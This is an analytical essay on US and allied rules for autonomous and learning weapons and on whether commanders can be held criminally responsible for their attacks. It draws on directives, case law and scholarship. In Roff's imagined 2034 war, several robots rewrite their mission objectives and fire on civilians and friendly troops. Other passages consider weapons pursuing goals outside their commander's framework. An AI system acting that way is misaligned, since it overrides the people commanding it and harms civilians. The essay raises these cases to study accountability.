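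The heads of the combatant commands, which run American military operations, must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing, operator training and approval. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. A commander who sends a weapon over a forest when it was tested only over desert has probably broken the directive, even if nothing goes wrong. Commanders therefore need to know what the tests covered, and the directive requires the services to train them and operators in the weapon's limitations, including what an enemy might do to it.

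The directive doesn't specify what a commander must write down about a particular mission. Orders and logs will provide some record, but an investigator may find extensive files on the weapon's approval and nothing on why the commander thought it would be safe to use it for two hours over ten square kilometres. Devitt's proposed advance control directive would fill that gap.

The services mostly develop weapons and the combatant commands use them, but that separation may soon narrow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for uncrewed systems to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, and will ask Congress to give it some of the powers of a service. Such a command could both develop learning weapons and send them into battle. It might then correct failures in the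 field faster, but fewer people outside the command would have a reason to object.

### What counts as human judgement

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. The primer quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

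This flexibility is useful because a ship's gun facing an incoming missile needs different rules from a drone searching a valley for two hours. But it gives commanders few standards for checking their own decisions. An officer who studies the valley for a day and one who thinks for a minute before accepting the area a planning program suggests have both decided how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

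The directive is stricter about time and area. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period, area and other constraints its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A drone with a working radio can do either, one that the enemy has jammed can only stop, and one whose navigation has failed may do neither.

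None of this prohibits a weapon that nobody can contact after launch. But the directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Without a radio link, the weapon would have to detect its own unintended behaviour and shut itself down. The directive doesn't specify whether that would be enough, so the reviewing officials would have to decide.

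### Weapons that change after approval

The directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn in the field. Its closest requirement is to test whether an AI system's "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The Department of Defense wants this so that people can quickly correct any unintended behaviour they discover. The rule suits a system that learns only when engineers retrain it between missions, but does not address a weapon that retrains itself.

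Later changes to a weapon also need testing, to confirm that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of such a change, though the directive doesn't. If that reading is right, a weapon that updates itself every night would need a new test after each update. No armed force could fly hundreds of test missions a day, so the directive would effectively rule out continual learning without mentioning it. But the Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much testing a change needs, and could accept automated checks in a simulator. The text allows both readings, and a future version should make clear which is intended.

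The three senior officials have to review a modified weapon again only if it differs "substantially" from the one they approved, for example in its algorithms, targets or surroundings. This standard is hard to apply to learned software because the effect of retraining is generally unpredictable, according to the department's own test guidance. An office in a hurry could call an update minor before anyone has tested it, and nobody could prove it wrong. It would be safer to test the update first and then decide whether the change is substantial.

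These requirements depend on someone noticing that a weapon has changed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, which Pentagon guidance encourages. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.

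The ten projects were drawn from more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey can't show how often the department breaks the directive. The staffing figures are more informative. The division that helps teach the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people but had only three in February 2026.

### The senior review and the ways around it

The valley weapon would need the senior review because an operator who releases it has chosen only a general class of target, such as missile launchers, and the directive does not count that as selecting a target. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they aim at objects rather than people.

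The exemption is understandable because these defensive weapons have to act fast and usually fire at missiles or drones. But it also seems to cover the Patriot's automatic mode, despite the shootdowns of 2003. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and the directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. The weapon must still be tested and reviewed for legality, so a waiver saves time by removing the senior check on whether those duties were carried out properly. Congress now requires the department to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

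Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it under the original 2012 directive. An official asked about this in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department still disclosed little three years later. The silence could mean that few weapons need the review, that offices avoid it, or that it works in secret. The department must now report to Congress every year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, so at least some legislators should learn how the review is being used.

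### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. The department does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. The department must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but it could make a change before the public hears about it.

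*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the directive has a fixed revision schedule for the first time. Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this quickly. But US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to question whether the first deadline, 90 days, allowed enough analysis, and to ask how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops.

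Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) predicted that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while "retaining" a human in the loop for lethal ones. But the 2023 directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so adding that requirement would make the rules for lethal weapons stricter.

The memorandum says that Americans' trust in their armed forces rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". It defines the chain of command as the line of designated people who pass down authority and control for a lawful purpose. It also says commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable".

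That last phrase has a narrower meaning than it seems to on its own. It refers to obligations in the same paragraph about censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. The paragraph doesn't mention strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes accountability under the memorandum more generally, as resting with agency leaders and commanders. That fits the document's spirit, but a lawyer would need a different text to show that a commander answers for a drone's attack on an ambulance.

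The memorandum's technical definitions could matter more to commanders. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Once a drone with no antenna is in the air, nobody can do that. This definition would exclude weapons that the 2023 directive allows if the department applied it strictly to each flight, but it would exclude very little if people could satisfy it by examining the results afterwards and correcting the next version.

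### Doctrine in which AI acts first

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that currently "a human initiates actions". It foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

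These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they don't authorise anyone to use such a system today. The same doctrine says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That promises more than the directive does, but because it was only a statement to a journalist, a later official could drop it without revising any rule.

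A commander who monitored attacks instead of initiating them could no longer prevent one by doing nothing. The commander would have to notice a bad attack and stop it in time, and the Patriot crews had about a minute to do that.

Much of the AI used in targeting isn't inside a weapon. The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to a program that lists targets for officers to approve. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning.

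The case for doing so became more urgent after an American strike hit a girls' school in Iran in February 2026, killing more than 100 people. According to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, the United States mistook the school for a military target, and an AI targeting system had played a part in the planning. The Pentagon hasn't released its findings, so it is unclear whether the software contributed to the mistake. A rule that covers only the weapon could fail to cover a mistake made days before launch.

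### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but the directive requires legal reviews anyway. Reviewers generally consider a weapon's normal or expected use, since people can use almost any weapon illegally.

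A lawyer can learn most of what matters about a rifle from its design, but reviewing a learning weapon requires test results that show how often it mistakes an ambulance for a launcher. Any weakness in the tests is therefore a weakness in the legal review. The lawyer may also have to attach conditions, such as a ban on use near towns, which protect people only if the commander receives them.

The legal review has to happen at a particular moment, which causes difficulty if the weapon keeps changing. Suppose lawyers clear the valley weapon in March, and an update in April makes it better at finding camouflaged launchers but worse at recognising ambulances. Its name and airframe are the same, but it is no longer the weapon they cleared. The American directive covers this case in principle, because it also requires a legal review of modifications.

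Engineers could run a fixed set of legally important tests, involving ambulances, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender, on every new version of a weapon's software. Lawyers would reopen the legal review whenever the results got worse. This could work if each version stayed unchanged once released. A weapon that updates itself in flight would have to pause until the results were in, or else operate with software that no lawyer had considered.

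US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is pushing to speed up these reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. A memo he signed on 28 September, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It also forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk". Ten days may be plenty of time to review a net or a jammer. But when learned software changes, reviewers often need to repeat the safety review to find out whether the change created a new risk.

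### British and French rules

Britain has ratified the protocol and carries out Article 36 reviews. Its 2024 rules on dependable AI are broader than the American directive. They apply to AI throughout defence, including office software, and require each part of the organisation to name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. One advantage of this breadth is that the rules cover programs that only suggest targets. But Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, so it has no obvious counterpart to the American rule that certain weapons must go to three named officials. The Ministry of Defence's 2026 call for evidence on uncrewed systems suggests that more changes are coming.

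France has more directly addressed weapons that alter themselves. In a 2021 opinion, its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, said France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. It described these as weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework, particularly on whom or what to attack, without any human command assessing the situation. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, subject to conditions.

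The French test would exclude a weapon that taught itself to attack a new kind of vehicle, whereas the test under the American directive would be whether the change was substantial. The French test has its own weakness, because a weapon can learn to attack many more lorries without changing any written rule.

### Who may judge a model unfit?

These rules assume that the government decides whether a weapon is ready, but in early 2026 a supplier made its own judgment. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense",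 but that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power" them. On 27 February, the report says, the government ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

NSPM-11 gives the fullest account of the government's reasoning. The memorandum cites "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and says troops must be confident that their tools will be available when needed. It requires the government to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that a mission depends on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

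Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, still called Anthropic a national security risk later in the year, Hindustan Times reports. He also said there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level. Period". Under the directive, his office is one of three that must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

Both sides have a point, partly because they have different worries. Anthropic knows of failures in its models that a buyer may take months to discover. The government knows the mission, the enemy and the alternatives, and its officials answer to voters. A company that could switch off a weapon during a battle would have a power that no one in the chain of command had given it. But if a company declines beforehand to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe, the government can still buy from someone else, and no commander has come to rely on the product.

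Amodei's argument concerns frontier models, the large general-purpose systems that companies like Anthropic sell, so it doesn't show that a small frozen classifier for radars is unreliable. It was also a judgement about the models of early 2026, so someone has to keep testing whether it is still true.

OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts also rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI describes a company's role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". If its account is right, the Pentagon can work with a supplier that sets this limit, and the dispute with Anthropic was at least partly about who makes the final decision.

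The directive gives suppliers no formal part in the senior review. It would be better to have the supplier state in writing what its model can't do reliably and, if the three officials disagree and go ahead, to have them explain why in writing. The government would still make the decision, and a commander who later received the weapon could find out that the supplier had advised against it.

### The talks in Geneva

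No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons because accountability can't pass to machines, and states should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. In a 2023 report, the convention's expert group added that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The American directive sets very similar limits on time and area.

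The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants binding rules that go further. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people. It would allow the rest under strict limits. The first ban bears most directly on learning weapons. A weapon that stopped learning before deployment might avoid this ban if tests showed how it behaved in the places where a commander meant to use it, although its effects would be hard to explain if its makers couldn't state the rule its network follows. A weapon that changed its choice of targets during a mission would almost certainly be banned.

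About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support a ban, and argues that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. In 2023 it instead issued a non-binding political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

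The expert group adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026. On 21 November the parties agreed to draw up an instrument within two years, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Because any party can block consensus, the final text may well use a word as flexible as "appropriate". Until then, a commander's duties depend mainly on the existing law of war and the rules of the commander's own country.

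## When is a commander criminally responsible for what the weapon does?

Suppose the weapon over the valley destroys an ambulance and kills the four people inside. The commander who released it may have broken a directive, but that alone isn't a war crime. A prosecutor could charge the commander under the doctrine of command responsibility, as a superior who failed to control a subordinate, or directly, as the person who used the weapon. Command responsibility requires less knowledge on the commander's part, but it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Charging the commander as the user doesn't depend on a subordinate's crime, but some courts would require proof that the commander was nearly certain the attack would hit civilians.

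### From Yamashita to Bemba

Command responsibility has three main elements. The accused must have had effective control over subordinates, meaning a material ability to prevent or punish their crimes. The accused must also have known about the crimes, or had no good excuse for not knowing, and have failed to do what they could to prevent or punish them.

The best-known early case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. American prosecutors listed 123 acts by his troops, including a campaign in Batangas Province that killed more than 25,000 civilians. They didn't allege that he had committed or ordered any of them. In *In re Yamashita* (1946), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that a commander must take the appropriate measures within his power to protect civilians and prisoners, and can be personally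 responsible for failing to do so. Justice Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's communications and organisation, and were now charging him with failing to control his troops properly.

Murphy's objection has less force when the enemy jams a weapon's radio link and then complains that nobody called off the attack, though it seems to fit that case too. Unlike Yamashita, who didn't choose to lose touch with his soldiers, a commander who expects jamming chooses to launch a weapon that keeps attacking without a link.

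In 1977 states wrote the doctrine of command responsibility into Additional Protocol I. Article 86 does not excuse superiors for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have known of it, and did not take "all feasible measures within their power". Article 87 adds the duties behind this rule, which an advisory note by the International Committee of the Red Cross describes as preventing grave breaches and, where necessary, suppressing and reporting them.

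The Čelebići judgments of 1998 and 2001, about a prison camp in Bosnia, did much to define effective control. The judges of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal considered whether the accused had real power over subordinates, with or without a formal title. A title creates only a presumption of control, which the defence can rebut.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), is the most recent major version of the doctrine. The court's leading case on it concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, the head of a Congolese militia that entered the Central African Republic in October 2002 to support the country's president against a rebellion. His soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged there. The trial judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, but the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two.

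The majority in the International Criminal Court's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) held that commanders can't be blamed for failing to do what was beyond their power. It also held that trial judges must specify what the commander should have done, and can't just list measures that might have helped. The court's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) adds that the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate crimes in a foreign country, and had wrongly faulted Bemba for the poor results of inquiries he had ordered. The two dissenting judges replied that the majority had accepted his account uncritically, and that he had not pointed to any investigation he had tried and found impossible. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* complains that the majority set the bar for commanders "quite low", and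 Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* finds that the judgment left problems with the remote-commander reasoning unresolved.

A commander whose drone exploded behind enemy lines could use this reasoning to explain a limited investigation. It would be less useful for defending the decision to launch, because the person who releases a drone can always choose not to. The prosecutor would still have to specify what the commander should have done, such as wait two hours for the smoke over the valley to clear.

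Article 28 also says that the crimes must result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. In Bemba's case, some judges would have required a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes, while others thought that no causal link was necessary. A causal link could be easier to prove for a weapon than for soldiers. If the weapon's sensor data survive, investigators can run them through the corrected software that the commander neglected to install and see whether the weapon would still have attacked the ambulance.

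### What the commander should have known

Suppose the weapon tends to mistake ambulances for launchers in smoke. The main legal texts treat two cases differently. In one, a report warning of this sits unopened at the commander's headquarters. In the other, nobody has sent a warning and the commander never asked how the weapon performs in smoke.

| Rule | What counts, short of actual knowledge | Unopened report | Never asked |
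|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Having information that should have led to the right conclusion | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
| Yugoslav tribunal | "Reason to know", from available information that gives notice | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
| Rome Statute, military commanders | "Should have known" | Probably enough | Possibly enough |
| Rome Statute, civilian superiors | Consciously disregarding information that clearly indicated the crimes | Not enough, unless left unopened on purpose | Not enough |

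The differences may be smaller than the wording suggests. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* treats the first three formulas as essentially one concept, constructive knowledge. But Buchan and Tsagourias cite an early decision in the Bemba case, where ICC judges read "should have known" as a duty to find out, whether or not any information was available. The trial judges didn't settle the point, because they found that Bemba actually knew.

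The information needn't be about a particular crime. The judges in the Čelebići appeal gave the example of a commander who hears that some soldiers have a violent or unstable character, or were drinking before a mission. A test report showing that a classifier becomes unreliable in smoke is at least as informative.

Buchan and Tsagourias conclude from the ICC's standard that commanders can't plead a lack of technical expertise and must scrutinise what the weapon reports. Failures seen in training, or reported in technical papers or even the press, can put them on notice. They accept that a reasonable commander can't foresee everything a highly autonomous weapon will do in a new environment, but argue that such a commander wouldn't release a weapon where it is untested or its behaviour can't be reliably predicted. The question for a court is then whether the commander knew enough to release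 the weapon at all, which is much easier to answer than whether the commander could foresee the attack on the ambulance.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, interprets the law more narrowly, holding commanders liable for failing to investigate only if they first receive some alarming information. It raises the question of whether a robot's mistaken killing of a civilian puts its commander on notice about that robot only, or about every robot of the same model. It also raises the question of whether mistaking a civilian for a soldier gives notice that the robot may misjudge proportionality too.

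The answer to the first question depends largely on whether the weapon keeps learning. Fifty weapons with the same frozen software and sensors share the same faults, so a wrongful attack by one is a warning about all fifty. If each has kept learning from its own missions, the fault may belong to only one of them. The commander then has a better excuse for trusting the other forty-nine, but less reason to trust them, because each may have learned faults of its own.

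### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

All of this assumes that the weapon can stand in for a subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias think it can, because it works inside a military system of command and control. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, thinks it can't, however predictable it is, because the doctrine concerns a relationship between two people and a weapon is an object with no legal duties to break.

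Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with Spadaro about how to apply the ten signs of effective control that the trial judges used in Bemba's case. These include the power to issue orders, to send forces into battle and withdraw them, to promote and discipline them, and to represent their ideology. Buchan and Tsagourias say that most of the list fits an autonomous cyber weapon, since a commander can direct, restrict, replace or withdraw it. Spadaro replies that promotion, discipline and ideology make sense only for people, and that commanders direct, restrict and replace every weapon they own. A howitzer, for example, is not considered a subordinate just because a commander can move it or take it out of service.

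Spadaro's argument is stronger. Buchan and Tsagourias also acknowledge a limit to their approach. They doubt that control is effective when a weapon works too fast to supervise or inside a closed network, and say that command responsibility can't arise at all if the weapon pursues a goal outside its commander's framework. Their version of the doctrine would therefore work best for closely supervised weapons, but a commander who lets such a weapon carry out a bad attack may be directly liable anyway.

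The requirement of an underlying crime is a bigger obstacle to holding the commander responsible. Human Rights Watch and Spadaro both hold that the subordinate must commit a complete crime, including its mental element. A weapon has no intentions in the sense that criminal law requires, so it doesn't commit the war crime of intentionally attacking protected people even if it destroys the ambulance.

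Buchan and Tsagourias offer two replies. The first is that a weapon could meet the Rome Statute's definitions of intent and knowledge, because it can register that firing will destroy its target. Even if that counts as awareness, it doesn't resolve the ambulance case. If the classifier labelled the ambulance a launcher, the weapon was at most "aware" that it would destroy a launcher, which is lawful.

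They prefer to reply that the weapon's wrongful act is enough, even without a guilty mind. They point out that a commander who fails to stop a mentally impaired soldier from killing civilians is still liable, even though the soldier isn't. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can ever form a criminal intention. Their proposal would also make commanders answer for mistakes by a weapon that would not be crimes if a soldier made them. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry lacks the intent for the war crime of attacking civilians, so the soldier's commander has no crime to answer for.

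This dispute stems from an older one about what the commander is guilty of. Buchan and Tsagourias see command responsibility as punishment for neglecting a duty, triggered by the subordinate's act. On that view, it matters less whether the subordinate had a guilty mind. But they concede that Article 28 is worded as liability for the subordinates' crimes, and Spadaro cites a leading commentary that calls this the prevailing view. A court that takes the wording seriously would need to find that a subordinate committed a crime before it could convict the commander.

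A commander also can't punish a weapon. Spadaro argues that this rules out effective control, understood as the ability to carry out a superior's duties. That goes too far, because effective control is usually defined as the ability to prevent *or* punish, and a commander can sometimes prevent. Buchan and Tsagourias also offer a plausible reading of the word "repress" in the Rome Statute, which judges have said includes restraining or holding back. Patching the software or withdrawing the weapon could meet that definition. The inability to punish a weapon is therefore a weaker objection than the absence of a crime.

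### Roff's argument from learning

Spadaro's objection would apply even to a simple weapon that always did what its commander expected. Heather Roff, by contrast, bases her objection on learning. Roff, in *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, imagines a war in 2034 in which several American robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. Her argument has four steps:

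1. Command responsibility requires that the commander had control and knowledge.
2. A learning robot's programming structure makes it impossible to control.
3. The commander therefore has neither control over what it does nor knowledge of it.
4. So no court can properly hold the commander responsible, and legal responsibility for such violations disappears from the battlefield.

Strict liability would avoid this conclusion by making commanders guilty whenever their robots broke the law, whatever they had known or done. Roff is right that this would destroy the doctrine of command responsibility, which exists to make commanders find things out and act on them. Under strict liability, an officer who spent a week studying the weapon would be as guilty as one who didn't read the manual.

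The argument is weakest at its second step, which is convincing for robots that rewrite their own objectives but not for a frozen weapon, which can't. The commander of a frozen weapon can choose where and when it flies, and can know how often it fails under tested conditions. That doesn't give the commander control over every attack, but commanders of soldiers don't have that either. The argument also omits negligence, which requires less than knowledge but more fault than strict liability. Under its "should have known" standard, the ICC can already convict a commander who carelessly failed to find out, if there is an underlying crime.

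Better testing could therefore answer much of Roff's objection, but it wouldn't affect Spadaro's.

### The doctrine as a design standard

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine of command responsibility to clarify "meaningful human control". He proposes that the term should mean the control a commander needs to command responsibly. A weapon would have to let commanders understand what it can and can't do, limit at least the time and area of its operation, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

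His example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian objects for targets slightly more often than a person would. The commander could use it on stretches of road far from any town, at hours with little traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Attack helicopters, whose human pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians, would cover the towns. If the weapon needed supervision, the commander would also set beforehand whether it stops if it loses contact.

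Miller denies that unforeseeable behaviour creates a loophole. He compares such behaviour to an error that makes a satellite-guided bomb hit a house. The first accident is probably not a violation, because the commander reasonably relied on tested technology. But the commander must then have the accident investigated and try to prevent another. A commander who keeps using the bombs without taking these steps could be criminally liable. Miller says that an autonomous weapon's behaviour is truly unforeseeable only the first time.

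This is persuasive for a faulty guidance unit, but each failure of a learned system can look like the first. The weapon might attack a tractor in March, a bus in the rain in April and a lorry beside a generator in May. Nobody is ever on notice if each accident is described in that much detail, but everyone is on notice after March if the failure is described as attacking a civilian vehicle. The broader description is better for deciding whether to investigate, because an investigator needs to look for a common cause. The narrower one is fairer when a court decides what a particular commander could have foreseen, unless the investigation has found a cause that links the accidents.

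Miller recognises that investigators may be unable to work out why the software acted as it did. He concludes that without "understandable AI", commanders would probably have to restrict such a weapon severely or stop using it. A drone that sends back no video and destroys itself falls even further short of his standard, because the commander may never learn that a first accident happened.

### The house in Sana'a

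*Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (Scherer, 2016) describes a fictional case in which each officer's conduct looks reasonable. An army sends fifty autonomous weapons of a proven model to a war in the Persian Gulf region. One of them had already been used in fighting in Caucasus towns without any violation of the law. A major assigns that weapon to a platoon fighting block to block in Sana'a. The platoon's lieutenant, who has lost several men to snipers, orders the weapon to accompany a squad and strike any sniper nest it detects. The lieutenant has given the same order to other units without trouble.

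In the Caucasus, snipers had often used houses with certain features. The weapon finds a similar house in Sana'a and fires a rocket-propelled grenade at it. There are no snipers inside, and the grenade kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised the house was a poor place for a sniper, because glare from a nearby glass building spoils the view when American patrols usually pass.

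Scherer distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that an officer would have needed. "Type training" covers how the model works and learns, and "unit familiarity" is knowledge of what a particular machine has learned in its battles. A soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other, because howitzers don't learn. With this weapon, an officer could know the model thoroughly and still not know that this particular machine had learned to treat a certain kind of house as suspect.

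The general who sent all fifty had at most been trained on this type of weapon, and could hardly have studied fifty combat histories. The major could have looked up this unit's record, but it would have shown successful service in towns, which would have seemed a reason to use it. The lieutenant may have known about the glare but not that the weapon ignored it. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, none of them seems to have had alarming information. Under the ICC's, a prosecutor could argue that the general or the major should have asked whether anyone had tested the unit again before moving it from one country to another. That is the most promising argument, but the prosecutor would still lack an underlying crime.

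Scherer concludes that the existing rules of command responsibility can't ensure that a person answers for the attack, and that states should write new rules or heavily amend the old. An army could also prevent much of the problem by freezing the software. Type training would then cover every machine with the same version, and could include a warning that the developers had used houses in the Caucasus as training examples. If an army insisted that the software keep learning, it could restore a tested version whenever a unit changed theatres. An officer who skipped that step after the deaths in Sana'a would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

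### The commander as the weapon's user

If the weapon is legally just a tool, a court can treat the commander as the person who used it. The difficulty is then the commander's state of mind, because Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge for most crimes. A commander who wants civilians to die has intent, and so does one who is aware that they will die "in the ordinary course of events", a phrase ICC judges have interpreted to mean virtual certainty.

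Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. The ICC's trial judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, held that Article 30 of the Rome Statute doesn't include it. Additional Protocol I, however, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which includes recklessness according to the ICRC's commentary, cited by Spadaro. The Yugoslav tribunal took the same view when it tried Stanislav Galić, whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo.

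Ford, a US Army lawyer, would extend direct liability to culpable negligence in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017). The jurist Antonio Cassese described such negligence as conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards". Ordinary carelessness would not be enough. Ford thinks test results would be central to such a case because they show what a commander could reasonably believe about the weapon. But the ICC would probably not accept culpable negligence for attacks on civilians, since the Rome Statute defines that crime as "intentionally" attacking them.

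A prosecutor also has to show that the commander caused the deaths. Ford compares two cases. In the first, a missile destroys a civilian airliner ten seconds after launch, and its operator plainly caused the deaths. In the second, someone activates a weapon in January and it shoots down an airliner in April. Here Ford would ask whether the weapon could tell civilian aircraft from military ones and how accurately, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether anyone had tested it in the same environment.

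By April the weapon may also have a new commander. International courts have generally refused to hold commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a successor who learns that a weapon already in place will cause a crime should have to stop it. That makes sense if someone can still recall the weapon.

Commanders also have a duty of precaution. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must cancel the attack if the expected harm would be excessive. Carelessness is enough to breach this duty, but as Spadaro points out, a breach isn't in itself an international crime. It can, however, make the commander's state responsible.

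### What a known 2 per cent error rate proves

Suppose the commander knows from tests that 2 per cent of the weapon's attacks hit a wrong target. If the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one wrong target in $n$ attacks is $1 - 0.98^n$.

| Attacks | Chance of at least one wrong target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

A 2 per cent chance of hitting a wrong target is far from virtual certainty for a single attack, but a commander who authorises 200 such attacks can be almost sure that at least one will hit a wrong target. A prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events.

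I think a court would probably reject this, and should.

Almost any weapon fails occasionally, so adding up the risk across attacks would make every long campaign an intentional crime. In Bemba's case, the appeal judges also tied the conviction to specific criminal acts instead of a broad pattern. That ruling was about how prosecutors must frame charges, not about intent, but it also favours judging each attack separately. For the attack that destroyed the ambulance, the commander knew only of a 2 per cent risk.

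The cause of a weapon's errors can matter more than their rate. Suppose nearly all of them happen because the weapon attacks whatever stands beside a generator lorry. If the field hospital in the valley has a generator lorry, the chance of a wrongful attack on this mission may be close to 100 per cent. A commander who knows both facts and still uses the weapon could have a state of mind very close to intent, even though the weapon's average error rate is still 2 per cent.

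| Standard | What the 2 per cent proves by itself | What a prosecutor or claimant still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intent under Article 30 | Very little | Proof that the commander wanted civilians hit, or was virtually certain that they would be |
| Recklessness | Awareness of a risk | Proof that the risk was serious and that taking it was unjustified |
| Culpable negligence | Little | A clear standard that the commander blatantly ignored |
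| Command responsibility | Probably notice of a danger | A human subordinate who commits a crime |
| Precaution | A reason to look for something safer | A safer option that was feasible |

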